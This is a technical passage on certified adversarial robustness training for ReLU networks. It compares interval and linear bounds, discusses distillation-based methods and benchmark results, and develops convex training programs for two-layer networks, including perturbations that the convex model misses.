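Verifiers have moved towards tighter bounds, but the leading methods for training certifiable ReLU networks still use interval arithmetic, which gave the loosest bound on the example g. A tighter bound usually certifies more images on a conventionally trained network, but using it as a training loss often produces a network on which fewer images can be certified. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues compared five bounds to find out why.

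### Interval bounds as a training loss

Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries a box through the network. If the inputs to an affine layer lie in a box with centre μ and radius r (one radius per coordinate), its outputs lie in the box with

centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU turns the interval [l, u] into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. The resulting bounds on the margins go into the loss as in Wong and Kolter's method, so the loss is again a sound upper bound on the worst case. Each affine layer needs two matrix products instead of one, and the hidden neurons need no backward passes of their own.

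The intervals of an untrained network can be so wide that training at the full radius fails. Gowal and colleagues, who introduced the method, therefore raised ε gradually from zero over hundreds of passes through the data. They also minimised κ · (clean loss) + (1 − κ) · (interval loss), lowering κ from 1 to 0 over the same period, as described in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026).

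### Five bounds compared

Besides IBP, Jovanović and colleagues trained with CROWN and with DeepZ, which uses the same parallel lines as Wong and Kolter's backward pass. They also trained with hBox, which uses the interval [0, u] for an unstable neuron but keeps the exact relation z = a for one that is always on, and with a hybrid that computes the hidden-layer ranges with intervals and the final margins with CROWN.

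To measure tightness, they took a conventionally trained MNIST network, plotted the share of images each bound certified at each radius, and computed the area under the curve. They then trained new networks with each bound and certified them with the same bound. The radius was 0.3 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The table gives certified accuracies as percentages.

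| Bound | Tightness | MNIST, dense | MNIST, conv. | Fashion, dense | Fashion, conv. | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 74.0 | 86.8 | 40.4 | 52.0 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 57.0 | 83.7 | 39.6 | 47.1 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| Hybrid | 2.15 | 70.5 | 75.4 | 41.1 | 40.0 | 27.5 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 64.2 | 69.8 | 35.0 | 34.0 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 57.3 | 70.2 | 30.2 | 31.5 | 23.4 | out of memory |

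The conditions were well matched only on MNIST, where training with each bound used 200 passes over the data and separately tuned settings. On CIFAR-10, IBP and the hybrid had 3,200 passes, while hBox and DeepZ had 240 and used random projections to estimate their bounds. Each figure also comes from a single run, and IBP's two MNIST figures each come from the best of ten runs. On the dense network, IBP's ten runs averaged 70.7 per cent, about the same as the hybrid's 70.5. When Jovanović and colleagues doubled the learning rate for that network, the hybrid reached 70.3 per cent and IBP 61.1. The result for the convolutional network is much more reliable, because IBP stayed at least 15 points ahead of DeepZ and CROWN under every initialisation, optimiser and amount of data they tried.

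Whether looser bounds train better networks also depends on the perturbation radius. On MNIST at radius 0.1, DeepZ outperformed IBP on both networks, with 92.5 per cent against 89.5 on the dense one and 94.9 against 94.6 on the convolutional one.

Tighter bounds can't in themselves explain why training with hBox gave worse results than IBP on all six networks. hBox is never looser than IBP, so with the weights that are best for IBP, it certifies at least as many images as IBP does. The best weights for hBox must certify at least that many. Gradient descent evidently fails to find such weights.

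### Bounds that jump

Jovanović and colleagues propose two reasons for this failure. One is that some bounds are discontinuous functions of the weights. An example is the single neuron z = ReLU(x + w), where x lies between −1 and 1 and training adjusts w. For w between −1 and 1, the neuron is unstable, and its true minimum and interval lower bound are both 0. CROWN, however, uses the lower line z ≥ 0 when w ≤ 0 and z ≥ x + w when w > 0. Its lower bound on z is 0 up to w = 0, drops to −1 just beyond, and climbs back to 0 at w = 1. The gradient is zero just before the drop, so it doesn't indicate that the bound is about to fall.

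The hybrid also has these jumps, which come from CROWN. hBox has jumps where a neuron becomes stable, because it switches there from an interval to the exact relation. DeepZ has no jumps, because its two parallel lines converge to the ReLU as the neuron approaches stability.

The clearest evidence that jumps harm training comes from an experiment with deliberately loosened versions of IBP. One version widened every interval by a fixed amount on each side before the ReLU. The others widened intervals by at most that amount, but the widening jumped as the weights changed. At one setting on MNIST, fixed widening gave a certified accuracy of 73.4 per cent. A version with few jumps reached 78.3 per cent, presumably because it was tighter, but with very many jumps training collapsed to 11.3 per cent.

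### Bounds that bend

The other proposed cause is sensitivity, meaning how complicated a function of the weights the bound is. Consider the neuron ReLU(wx + 0.5) with x between −1 and 1 and w > 0.5. Its input ranges from 0.5 − w to 0.5 + w. The interval bounds on its output are 0 and 0.5 + w, both linear in w. The parallel lines have slope s = (0.5 + w)/(2w), so the lower bound from DeepZ is

s(0.5 − w) = (0.25 − w²)/(2w),

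a ratio of polynomials. In the next layer, a weighted sum of M such terms can have M different denominators, and putting them over a common one multiplies the degree by M. The slopes there are ratios of these sums, which raises the degree again.

Jovanović and colleagues track how the bound changes as the first layer's weights move along a line. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the bound's degree can be as high as 60,000 with DeepZ or CROWN, whereas IBP's bound remains piecewise linear. Functions of high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent stops. But the degree is only an upper limit, and a function of high degree may still be nearly flat. The main evidence for the sensitivity argument is DeepZ, which has no jumps but still trained worse than IBP at the large radii.

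They also built many variants of these bounds to fix one defect or the other. Most of these changes made something else worse, and no variant did better than IBP.

### Later evidence

If jumps are a cause, smoothing them out should help. Suppose we average CROWN's bound on the first neuron over Gaussian noise in w with standard deviation 0.1. At w = 0 the average is about −0.46, halfway between the bound's values on either side of the jump, and the drop affects the gradient before w reaches it. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) cites work by Balauca and colleagues that uses Gaussian smoothing of the loss to make training with tight relaxations possible. This supports the view that the obstacle is optimisation.

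Another method, CROWN-IBP, starts training with the hybrid bound and shifts towards plain intervals. Jovanović and colleagues found that it scored 77.9 per cent on the dense MNIST network, against 74.0 for IBP, and 30.3 per cent on CIFAR-10, against 29.0. Kaulen and colleagues later tuned both methods with the same automated search. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, CROWN-IBP certified 60.94 per cent of images and IBP 55.99, and the best settings kept substantial weight on the tighter bound until the end of training. At 8/255, the best settings reduced that weight almost to zero, and IBP certified slightly more images than CROWN-IBP, 35.35 per cent against 34.41. Both proposed causes could explain this dependence on the radius, since jumps and varying slopes arise only at unstable neurons, and there are fewer of these at a smaller radius.

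They are probably only part of the explanation. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite a finding that IBP training, unlike other methods, makes the interval bounds tight on the trained network. The 2021 experiments fit this. On the convolutional MNIST network trained with IBP, intervals certified 86.8 per cent of images, while neither DeepZ nor CROWN certified more than 46.7. On the network trained with DeepZ, intervals certified 0.4 per cent. Tightness measured on a conventionally trained network is thus a poor guide to which bound will be tight after certified training.

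### Mixing an attack with an interval bound

Making the intervals tight restricts the weights severely and lowers clean accuracy. Newer methods therefore use only part of the interval bound and combine it with a PGD attack:

- MTL-IBP minimises (1 − α) · (loss at the attacked input) + α · (interval loss).
- CC-IBP mixes the margins in the same proportions and then computes the loss.
- SABR propagates intervals from a small box around the attacked input, inside the uncertainty set, instead of from the whole set.

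At α = 1 the first two are ordinary IBP, and at α = 0 they are adversarial training. In between, the loss may lie below the true worst case. In the earlier example where an attack on g fails from the clean input (−0.1, 0), it reports a margin of 1.5, while the interval bound is 1.5 − 3.8 = −2.3. With α = 0.01, the CC-IBP margin is

0.99 · 1.5 + 0.01 · (−2.3) ≈ 1.46,

although a perturbation exists that lowers the true margin to −0.4. De Palma uses this value of α for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 0.5 at 8/255.

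A low training loss therefore does not prove that the network is robust, even on the training images. The guarantee comes from a verifier run on the trained network, usually using branch and bound. De Palma first tries IBP, CROWN and a PGD attack on each image, then allows up to 600 seconds for branching. The small interval term still helps because it keeps the network simple enough for the verifier to finish.

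### Learning from a robust teacher

A network trained only on PGD examples is more accurate on clean images and more resistant to attacks than one trained for certification, but verifiers can prove almost nothing about it. De Palma uses such a network as a teacher for a second network of the same architecture. The method, CC-Dist, adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss that pulls the student's last hidden layer, under attack and over the interval bounds, towards the teacher's values on the clean image. At 2/255, the verifier certified 1.2 per cent of the first 500 test images for the teacher and 64.4 per cent for the student.

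Averaged over six runs at this radius, the teacher raised clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by about one percentage point, but certified accuracy changed by no more than the variation between runs.

Melis and colleagues transfer the teacher's class probabilities instead. Their method, AD-CERT, replaces the attack term of MTL-IBP with a measure of how far the student's probabilities on the attacked image are from the teacher's on the clean one. This gives each margin a finite target, whereas the usual attack loss keeps falling as margins grow. In their comparison at 2/255, AD-CERT certified 65.20 per cent of images and CC-Dist certified 59.80 per cent. However, De Palma's own CC-Dist network reached 64.60 per cent, so most of that difference probably comes from the training set-up.

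### Certified accuracy in 2026

The next table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent. Kaulen and colleagues list two settings for each method they tuned, and the table shows the one with the higher certified accuracy. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

| Method | Source | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
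| IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | Kaulen and colleagues | 80.15 / 64.44 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |
| CC-Dist | De Palma | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
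| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
| SortNet | Melis and colleagues | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 |

At 2/255, the newer methods have about nine percentage points more certified accuracy than IBP, and much higher clean accuracy. The best of them certifies about one point less than the network Kaulen supplied to the 2026 verification competition, which reached 66.04 per cent. On TinyImageNet, careful tuning of MTL-IBP raised certified accuracy more than either teacher method did.

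At 8/255, the best ReLU network certifies only half a point more than well-tuned IBP. SortNet, which uses no relaxation, leads by more than four points. Its architecture ensures that no score changes by more than the largest change to a pixel, so a margin above 2ε certifies the prediction. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limitation at this radius.

Part of the apparent progress since 2018 came from weak baselines. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark by Mao, Balauca and Vechev, retrained the main methods with systematic tuning and found that the recent methods' advantage shrank considerably. For example, it raised IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 from 52.85 to 55.99 per cent. The figures in the table are probably still too high, because researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, every method's trade-off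 between clean and certified accuracy at 2/255 became worse.

### Clean accuracy and training time

On the four-layer CIFAR-10 network in the 2021 experiments, clean accuracy was 70.0 per cent with conventional training and 39.8 per cent with IBP at 8/255. The larger networks in the table have a smaller but still substantial drop. Compared with their PGD-trained teachers, the AD-CERT students lost 9.5 points of clean accuracy at 2/255, 19.9 at 8/255 and 6.7 on TinyImageNet. The drop from conventional training is probably larger, since PGD training usually lowers clean accuracy too.

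IBP requires about twice the arithmetic of conventional training for each image, far less than Wong and Kolter's original method. But it also uses longer schedules. The IBP network above had 3,200 passes over the data and the conventional network 200, so training the IBP network takes roughly 30 times as long. The mixed methods use shorter schedules but also run the attack. De Palma's CIFAR-10 student networks had 160 passes at 2/255, with eight attack steps per batch. If each attack step counts as one ordinary training step, each batch takes about eleven times the usual computation. Training took about five hours on one graphics card for CIFAR-10 and four days for a reduced version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes.

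Verification can take much longer than training. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,585 hours verifying their selected SABR networks at 2/255 with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut the total to 227 hours and left the same networks on the frontier between clean and certified accuracy.

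## Convex training of a two-layer network and the perturbations it misses

Every training loss described so far is non-convex in the weights, so gradient descent may stop at a poor network. *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (Pilanci and Ergen, 2020) removes this obstacle for networks with one hidden layer by rewriting ordinary, non-robust training as a convex program with the same optimal value. The equivalence depends on the exact training data, so if an adversary changes the data, the convex loss can fall below the loss of the network it is supposed to represent.

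### From neurons to activation patterns

Let the rows of the matrix X be the n training inputs, each with d coordinates, and let y hold the labels. A network with m hidden neurons and a single output computes

f(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ ReLU(uⱼᵀx),

where uⱼ holds the incoming weights of neuron j and αⱼ is its output weight. A column of ones in X can take the place of bias terms. Training minimises

loss(Σⱼ αⱼ ReLU(Xuⱼ), y) + (β/2) Σⱼ (‖uⱼ‖₂² + αⱼ²).

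The second term is weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, and β > 0 sets its strength. The loss is convex in the predictions but not in the weights, because the predictions depend on the weights through a ReLU and a product, each of which makes the problem nonconvex.

Pilanci and Ergen deal with the ReLU by fixing activation patterns. The pattern D of a neuron with weights u is the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each data point where xₖᵀu ≥ 0 and a 0 elsewhere, so ReLU(Xu) = DXu. Infinitely many weight vectors share only finitely many patterns D₁, …, D_P. A vector u has the pattern Dᵢ if

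(2Dᵢ − I)Xu ≥ 0,

because 2Dᵢ − I has the entry 1 where the neuron must be on and −1 where it must be off. (A neuron whose input is exactly zero outputs zero under either entry.) These linear inequalities define a convex cone, and inside it the neuron's outputs on the training data are linear in u.

The product causes no trouble once we choose the right scale. Dividing u by a positive number t and multiplying α by t leaves the network unchanged. The penalty (‖u‖₂² + α²)/2 is smallest when ‖u‖₂ = |α|, and it then equals |α|‖u‖₂. A neuron with a positive output weight can therefore be represented by the single vector v = αu, and one with a negative output weight by w = |α|u. The convex program has one such pair for each pattern:

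minimise loss(Σᵢ DᵢX(vᵢ − wᵢ), y) + β Σᵢ (‖vᵢ‖₂ + ‖wᵢ‖₂)

subject to (2Dᵢ − I)Xvᵢ ≥ 0 and (2Dᵢ − I)Xwᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

The penalty is a group norm, the sum of the vectors' unsquared lengths, which tends to make most of the vectors exactly zero. Each non-zero vᵢ gives one neuron, with u = vᵢ/√‖vᵢ‖₂ and α = √‖vᵢ‖₂. Each non-zero wᵢ gives a neuron in the same way, but with a negative α.

### Why the optima agree

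The recovery formula turns any feasible point of the convex program into a network with the same predictions on X and the same penalty. The best network is therefore at least as good as the convex optimum, provided the network has at least one neuron for each non-zero vector.

For the converse, we can merge the neurons in any network that share a pattern and an output sign by adding their vectors. The sum stays in the cone, the predictions do not change, and the penalty does not grow, by the triangle inequality. The result is feasible for the convex program, so the convex optimum is at least as good as any network. *Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Mishkin, Sahiner and Pilanci, 2022) also gives a proof without duality.

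The width condition is m ≥ m*, where m* is the number of non-zero vectors in an optimal solution. Some optimal solution has m* ≤ n + 1, because the network's predictions on the n training points form an n-dimensional vector that is a scaled convex combination of vectors of the form ±ReLU(Xu). By Carathéodory's theorem, n + 1 of these vectors are enough to express the predictions.

Pilanci and Ergen's proof uses a dual problem with infinitely many constraints, one for every possible neuron. They group the constraints by activation pattern, which leaves a finite number, and take the dual again to get the convex program. The dual problem can also be used to bound how far any trained network is from the optimum.

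Gradient descent can miss this optimum. On five data points on a line, Pilanci and Ergen found that it got stuck when the network had eight neurons, and succeeded more often with 15 and 50. Mishkin and colleagues generated labels with a network of 100 neurons and then tried to learn them. Gradient descent ended at a suboptimal point in four of ten runs, while the convex solver always classified every training point correctly. However, the solver had an advantage, because its patterns included all those that gradient descent had visited.

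### A two-point example of a missed perturbation

Consider two training points on a line, x₁ = 0.1 with label +1 and x₂ = −0.5 with label −1, and a network without biases. A neuron with a positive weight is on at x₁ only, and one with a negative weight is on at x₂ only. (The zero weight has a pattern of its own, but its cone contains nothing else.) The constraints therefore reduce to v₁, w₁ ≥ 0 and v₂, w₂ ≤ 0. The network

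f(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 10ReLU(−x)

corresponds to v₁ = 2 and w₂ = −10, with v₂ and w₁ equal to zero. The convex model predicts 2 · 0.1 = 0.2 at x₁ and 10 · (−0.5) = −5 at x₂, exactly as the network does.

Suppose an adversary can move each point by up to ε = 0.2. Maximising the convex loss over δ with the patterns fixed underestimates the worst-case loss at x₁. The model's prediction there is 2(0.1 + δ), which is lowest at δ = −0.2, where it equals −0.2 and the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y · prediction) is 1.2. But the perturbed input is −0.1, where 2ReLU(x) is off and −10ReLU(−x) is on, so the real network outputs −1 and its loss is 2. At x₂ no allowed perturbation changes the pattern, and both the model and the network have a worst-case loss of 0.

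The coefficient 10 does not affect the convex model's prediction near x₁. If it were 1,000, the model's worst-case loss at x₁ would still be 1.2, but the network's would be 101, so the error can be arbitrarily large.

The error remains even after optimising the frozen-pattern loss. For a small β, the network −(10/3)ReLU(−x) minimises this loss. Its true average worst-case loss is 0.67, but the convex model gives 0.5. Therefore, even the optimal value is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

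A frozen pattern replaces each ReLU with a tangent, which never lies above it. When a perturbation flips a neuron, the neuron's true output is therefore higher than its output in the model. This makes the true score higher than the model's if the neuron's output weight is positive, and lower if it is negative. At x = −0.1, for example, the term 2ReLU(x) is 0 instead of the model's −0.2, and the term −10ReLU(−x) is −1 instead of the model's 0. Flips are therefore dangerous for a point with label +1 when the output weight is negative, and for a point with label −1 when it is positive.

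The frozen model is the network's linear approximation at the clean data, and FGSM would also produce δ = −0.2 at x₁. But FGSM would then run the real network on the perturbed input and get the loss of 2, while the convex model evaluates the same perturbation with the clean pattern.

Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022) identify this mechanism in *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks*. The convex loss equals the network's loss only where the linear constraints hold, so if a perturbation Δ makes X + Δ violate them, the convex loss can be low while the network's loss is high. In the example, the vector v₁ = 2 must give a non-negative value at x₁, but it gives −0.2 at the perturbed point. They therefore require the constraints to hold for every perturbation in the uncertainty set.

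### The number of patterns

Even without robustness, the exact program is rarely practical. Each data point xₖ defines a hyperplane xₖᵀu = 0 in the space of weights, and a neuron's pattern changes only when u crosses one of these hyperplanes. The patterns correspond to the regions between them. If X has rank r, their number satisfies

P ≤ 2 Σₖ C(n − 1, k) ≤ 2r(e(n − 1)/r)^r,

where C denotes a binomial coefficient and k runs from 0 to r − 1. The two-point example has r = 1, and the sum correctly gives 2. The simpler bound on the right can be very loose. For 40 points in the plane it is 11,239, while the sum is 80.

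The convex program has 2dP variables and 2nP linear inequalities, and Pilanci and Ergen bound the work of an interior-point solver by a multiple of d³r³(n/r)^(3r). For a fixed rank r, this is polynomial in the number of data points n. The best earlier exact method took time of order 2^m n^(dm), which is also exponential in the number of neurons m. The rank is low in some convolutional networks, where it is at most the number of weights in a filter, or 9 for a filter of 3 by 3 pixels. For a fully connected network on images, the rank can be in the hundreds. With 11,809 images of 784 pixels and full rank, the bound on P exceeds 10¹²⁰⁰. Pilanci and Ergen note that even a network with two neurons requires exponential dependence on the dimension unless P = NP (here the complexity classes).

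### Sampling the patterns

As a practical alternative, Pilanci and Ergen draw random vectors a₁, a₂, … from a Gaussian distribution, compute the pattern of each on X, and solve the program with only these patterns. This in effect sets the vectors for the omitted patterns to zero, so the sampled optimum cannot be lower than the exact one. Mishkin and colleagues prove that the two optima are equal if the sample contains all the patterns of an optimal network.

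That condition is hard to check because it refers to the solution one is looking for. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) trains models on human preferences with the sampled program, arguing that the optimum stays the same under mild conditions. Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, call the same condition impractical, which seems fairer than calling it mild.

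Bai and colleagues give a guarantee that does not depend on knowing the solution. Suppose the sample has

P_s ≥ (n + 1)/(ψξ) − 1

patterns, where ψ and ξ lie between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − ξ, the chance that one more random pattern would lower the optimum is at most ψ. The required number grows linearly with n and does not depend on the rank. For 1,000 data points and ψ = ξ = 0.1, it is 100,099.

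This limits the probability that the next pattern lowers the loss, but not the gap to the exact optimum. A pattern whose cone fills a millionth of the weight space is drawn about once in a million tries, even if it would lower the loss a lot. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they do not bound the gap directly, but argue that applying the result repeatedly makes a large gap unlikely.

In their test on 40 points in the plane, the loss hardly improved beyond 128 patterns. This is weak evidence about larger problems, because 40 such points allow at most 80 patterns, or 1,562 if the network has biases.

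Kim and Pilanci (2024) bound the gap itself in *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time*. They assume that the entries of X are independent and Gaussian, that the ratio c = n/d is a constant of at least 1, and that d is large. If the network's width is at least m* and at least 320(√c + 1)² log(n/δ), where δ here is a small failure probability, then with high probability the sampled optimum is at most C√(log 2n) times the exact one, for some constant C. The resulting algorithm runs in polynomial time. Apart from m*, the required width grows only logarithmically with n, but the constant is large. For 10,000 points in 10,000 dimensions and δ = 0.01, the second condition requires about 17,700 neurons. In their experiment with 300 points in ten dimensions, about 30 neurons were enough to bring the loss close to its lowest value. Real images are not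 Gaussian, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

Later experiments give different impressions of how much the choice of patterns matters. Mishkin and colleagues trained on a small medical dataset with 10, 100 or 1,000 patterns, repeating each setting with ten random samples. They found that the distribution of test accuracies was stable across strengths of weight decay, even with few patterns. Yin and Lesage-Landry measured the training objective instead. They trained networks of 100 neurons by gradient descent on five regression tasks, then tried to improve them with the convex program, using either all 100 of each network's patterns or a random half. The table shows the average reduction in the objective over ten runs, where a negative number means the convex program made the network worse.

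| Task | All 100 patterns | 50 of the 100 patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Servo | 23.71% | 14.00% |
| Machine | 9.74% | 5.63% |
| Solar | 3.76% | −3.21% |
| Rastrigin (synthetic) | 3.88% | −13.06% |
| Wine | 1.56% | −75.55% |

The usual program creates two neurons for each pattern, one for vᵢ and one for wᵢ, so 50 patterns give a width of 100. Yin and Lesage-Landry keep all 100 patterns at the same width by allowing each pattern only the output sign it had in the trained network. The trained network is then feasible, so the optimum cannot be worse. They use the same idea to train networks with a penalty on their sensitivity to input changes.

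The two sets of results are compatible, because a network with a higher training objective can still classify test data well. But they show that a global optimum over sampled patterns may be worse than the solution gradient descent finds.

### A faster solver

General interior-point solvers are slow even with a few dozen patterns. Bai and colleagues replaced them with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits the program into parts that are easy to solve separately. One copy of the variables appears in the loss, another in the group norm, and a third set of variables, which must be non-negative, represents the values of the constraints. Each iteration consists of three steps:

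- It solves a linear system for the copy in the loss.
- It shrinks each vector in the group norm towards zero and replaces negative constraint values with zero.
- It updates multipliers that penalise disagreement between the copies.

With the squared loss, the matrix of the linear system is the same at every iteration, so the solver factorises it only once. After that, the work per iteration grows with the square of the number of variables, compared with the cube for an interior-point method.

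To compare the methods, Bai and colleagues trained networks to distinguish the digits 2 and 8 in MNIST, using 11,809 images and 24 sampled patterns, which give at most 48 neurons. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Method | Time | Training loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 74 s | 422.4 | 98.86% |
| ADMM, ten iterations | 802 s | 223.2 | 98.90% |
| General solver | 14,879 s | 1.146 | 70.99% |

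ADMM took about a nineteenth of the general solver's time, but after ten iterations its training loss was still almost 200 times the optimum of the sampled program. More iterations, at roughly 35 seconds each, would have brought it closer. Stopping early helped here because the network with the lowest training loss overfitted badly. The overfitting depends on the loss function, since the general solver's network classified 98.21 per cent of test images correctly when trained with the cross-entropy loss. Gradient descent was the fastest method in both cases and about as accurate as ADMM. The sampling guarantee does not cover these experiments because it requires at least as many patterns as data points.

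Stopping ADMM early may also leave the constraints violated, because ADMM satisfies them only in the limit. The convex loss and the network's loss can then differ even on clean data. Bai and colleagues therefore compute the training loss from the recovered network. In a small test, they found only minor violations after 25 iterations.

### Dropping the constraints

The constraints are what make the program slow to solve, and Mishkin and colleagues showed that one can leave them out and repair the solution afterwards. Without them, vᵢ − wᵢ can be any vector uᵢ, and the problem becomes

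minimise loss(Σᵢ DᵢXuᵢ, y) + β Σᵢ ‖uᵢ‖₂.

Statisticians call this problem the group lasso, and fast gradient methods can solve it on a graphics card. It is also the exact training problem for a different network, made of "gated" ReLUs. A gated neuron outputs uᵀx when gᵀx ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, where g is a fixed vector with the required pattern. On 438 problems from 73 datasets, the solver of Mishkin and colleagues solved half the problems about 100 times faster than standard gradient methods. On CIFAR-10 its test accuracy was 56.4 per cent, compared with 54.3 per cent for the best of three gradient methods on the same gated network.

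Fixed gates also make it possible to recover a hidden network. In *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks*, Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci (2025) consider labels produced by a two-layer network with few non-zero weights. They prove that, for Gaussian inputs and under some conditions on the weights, gradient descent that keeps only the largest entries after each step recovers these weights exactly with high probability. Their theory assumes a full list of patterns. This list is much shorter for neurons with few non-zero weights, but the experiments still use only a sample of it.

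In a gated network, the vector g decides whether a neuron is on, regardless of the neuron's own input uᵀx. *Fixing the NTK* (2023) describes this as breaking the dependence between the patterns and the neurons' inputs. To recover an ordinary ReLU network, Mishkin and colleagues write each uᵢ as vᵢ − wᵢ, where both vectors lie in the cone of Dᵢ. Some patterns have cones too thin to allow this, but they can be ignored without loss. The predictions on X do not change, so without weight decay the result is an optimal ReLU network.

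With weight decay it is only approximately optimal, because v and w can be much longer than u. Mishkin and colleagues bound the sum of their lengths by (1 + 2κ)‖u‖₂, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero singular value of some subset of the data. κ is large when the cone is narrow. Kim and Pilanci's theorem relies on the same decomposition, and they show that for Gaussian data the lengths grow only by a factor of order √(log n).

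A narrow cone also brings back the problem with perturbations. Take the inputs (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) and the pattern that is on for (1, 0.1) only. Its cone contains the vectors whose second coordinate is at least ten times the absolute value of the first. The unconstrained solution u = (1, 0) gives the outputs 1 and 0. The shortest decomposition is v = (0.5, 5) and w = (−0.5, 5), whose lengths add up to about 10, and the ReLU network

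ReLU(0.5x₁ + 5x₂) − ReLU(−0.5x₁ + 5x₂)

gives the same two outputs (x₁ and x₂ are now coordinates). If an adversary lowers the second coordinate of (1, 0.1) by 0.1, the frozen-pattern model still outputs 1, because u ignores that coordinate. The real network's output falls to 0.5, and if the adversary lowers the coordinate by 0.2 it falls to 0.

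## Constraints that hold for every perturbation

Bai and colleagues require the pattern constraints to hold over the whole uncertainty set, so every remaining neuron stays either on or off throughout the neighbourhood of each training point. The convex loss then equals the network's loss for every allowed perturbation. But the constraints also rule out many networks, including some that are robust.

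### From pattern constraints to margin constraints

Let Δ be a matrix whose row δₖ perturbs the training point xₖ, with ‖δₖ‖∞ ≤ ε for every k. The constraint on vᵢ becomes

(2Dᵢ − I)(X + Δ)vᵢ ≥ 0 for every allowed Δ,

and wᵢ must satisfy the same condition. Each row involves only one data point, so we can treat the rows separately. Let sᵢₖ be 1 if pattern i has the neuron on at xₖ and −1 if it has the neuron off. Row k then requires

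sᵢₖxₖᵀvᵢ + min over δₖ of sᵢₖδₖᵀvᵢ ≥ 0.

By the dual-norm formula, the minimum is −ε‖vᵢ‖₁ for either sign. The infinitely many constraints on vᵢ therefore reduce to n inequalities,

(2Dᵢ − I)Xvᵢ ≥ ε‖vᵢ‖₁,

where every entry on the left must be at least the number on the right. For the ℓ2 ball the right-hand side is ε‖vᵢ‖₂, and for any other ℓp ball it is ε times the dual norm. Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci (2024), in *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization*, write the whole program in this general form.

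The constraint means that no neuron may switch inside the box around any training point. Every xₖ must be at an ℓ∞ distance of at least ε from the hyperplane on which the neuron's input is zero. This distance is |xₖᵀvᵢ|/‖vᵢ‖₁, so scaling vᵢ does not help to meet the constraint.

Bai and colleagues list every pattern that some perturbed matrix X + Δ can produce. There can be up to 2ⁿ of these, more than the clean data produce, although they expect the two numbers to be close when ε is small. The margin constraints make the extra patterns useless. If vᵢ is not zero, the right-hand side of its constraint is positive, so Dᵢ must be the pattern of vᵢ on the clean data. A pattern that only perturbed data can produce therefore forces vᵢ and wᵢ to be zero. Many clean patterns are useless too, because their cones are too thin to contain a nonzero vector that satisfies the margin.

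### The worst case in closed form

For the hinge loss, with labels yₖ of 1 or −1, let θₖ be the sum of vᵢ − wᵢ over all patterns that are on at xₖ. No neuron switches inside the box around xₖ, so the network's output there is the linear function θₖᵀ(xₖ + δₖ). The adversary wants to make yₖ times this output as small as possible. The best choice is δₖ = −εyₖ · sign(θₖ), which lowers it by ε‖θₖ‖₁. Substituting this gives the finite program

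minimise (1/n) Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖxₖᵀθₖ + ε‖θₖ‖₁) + β Σᵢ (‖vᵢ‖₂ + ‖wᵢ‖₂)

subject to (2Dᵢ − I)Xvᵢ ≥ ε‖vᵢ‖₁ and (2Dᵢ − I)Xwᵢ ≥ ε‖wᵢ‖₁ for every i.

The program is convex because θₖ is linear in the variables, norms are convex, and the hinge is a convex increasing function of the expression inside it. Each term of the loss is the exact robust loss of a linear classifier θₖ, which is different at each training point. The worst perturbation is the step that FGSM takes when it follows the gradient of the score, so FGSM finds the true worst case at this network's training points, although it can miss harmful perturbations of a general network.

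The cross-entropy loss works in the same way. With tₖ = 1 for one class and −1 for the other, Bai and colleagues use the loss log(1 + exp(−2tₖ · score)), which falls as tₖ times the score rises. The same perturbation is therefore the worst, and the robust loss is

log(1 + exp(−2(tₖxₖᵀθₖ − ε‖θₖ‖₁))).

The combined formula in their theorem omits the minus sign in front of tₖ, but the expressions in their proof include it. For the squared loss, the adversary pushes the prediction further from the target in the direction of the existing error. The worst squared error is therefore (|xₖᵀθₖ − yₖ| + ε‖θₖ‖₁)², and the program becomes a second-order cone program.

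### Why the optimal value is an upper bound

Take any feasible point of the program and build its network with the recovery formula of the previous section. For every allowed Δ, the constraints hold at X + Δ, so

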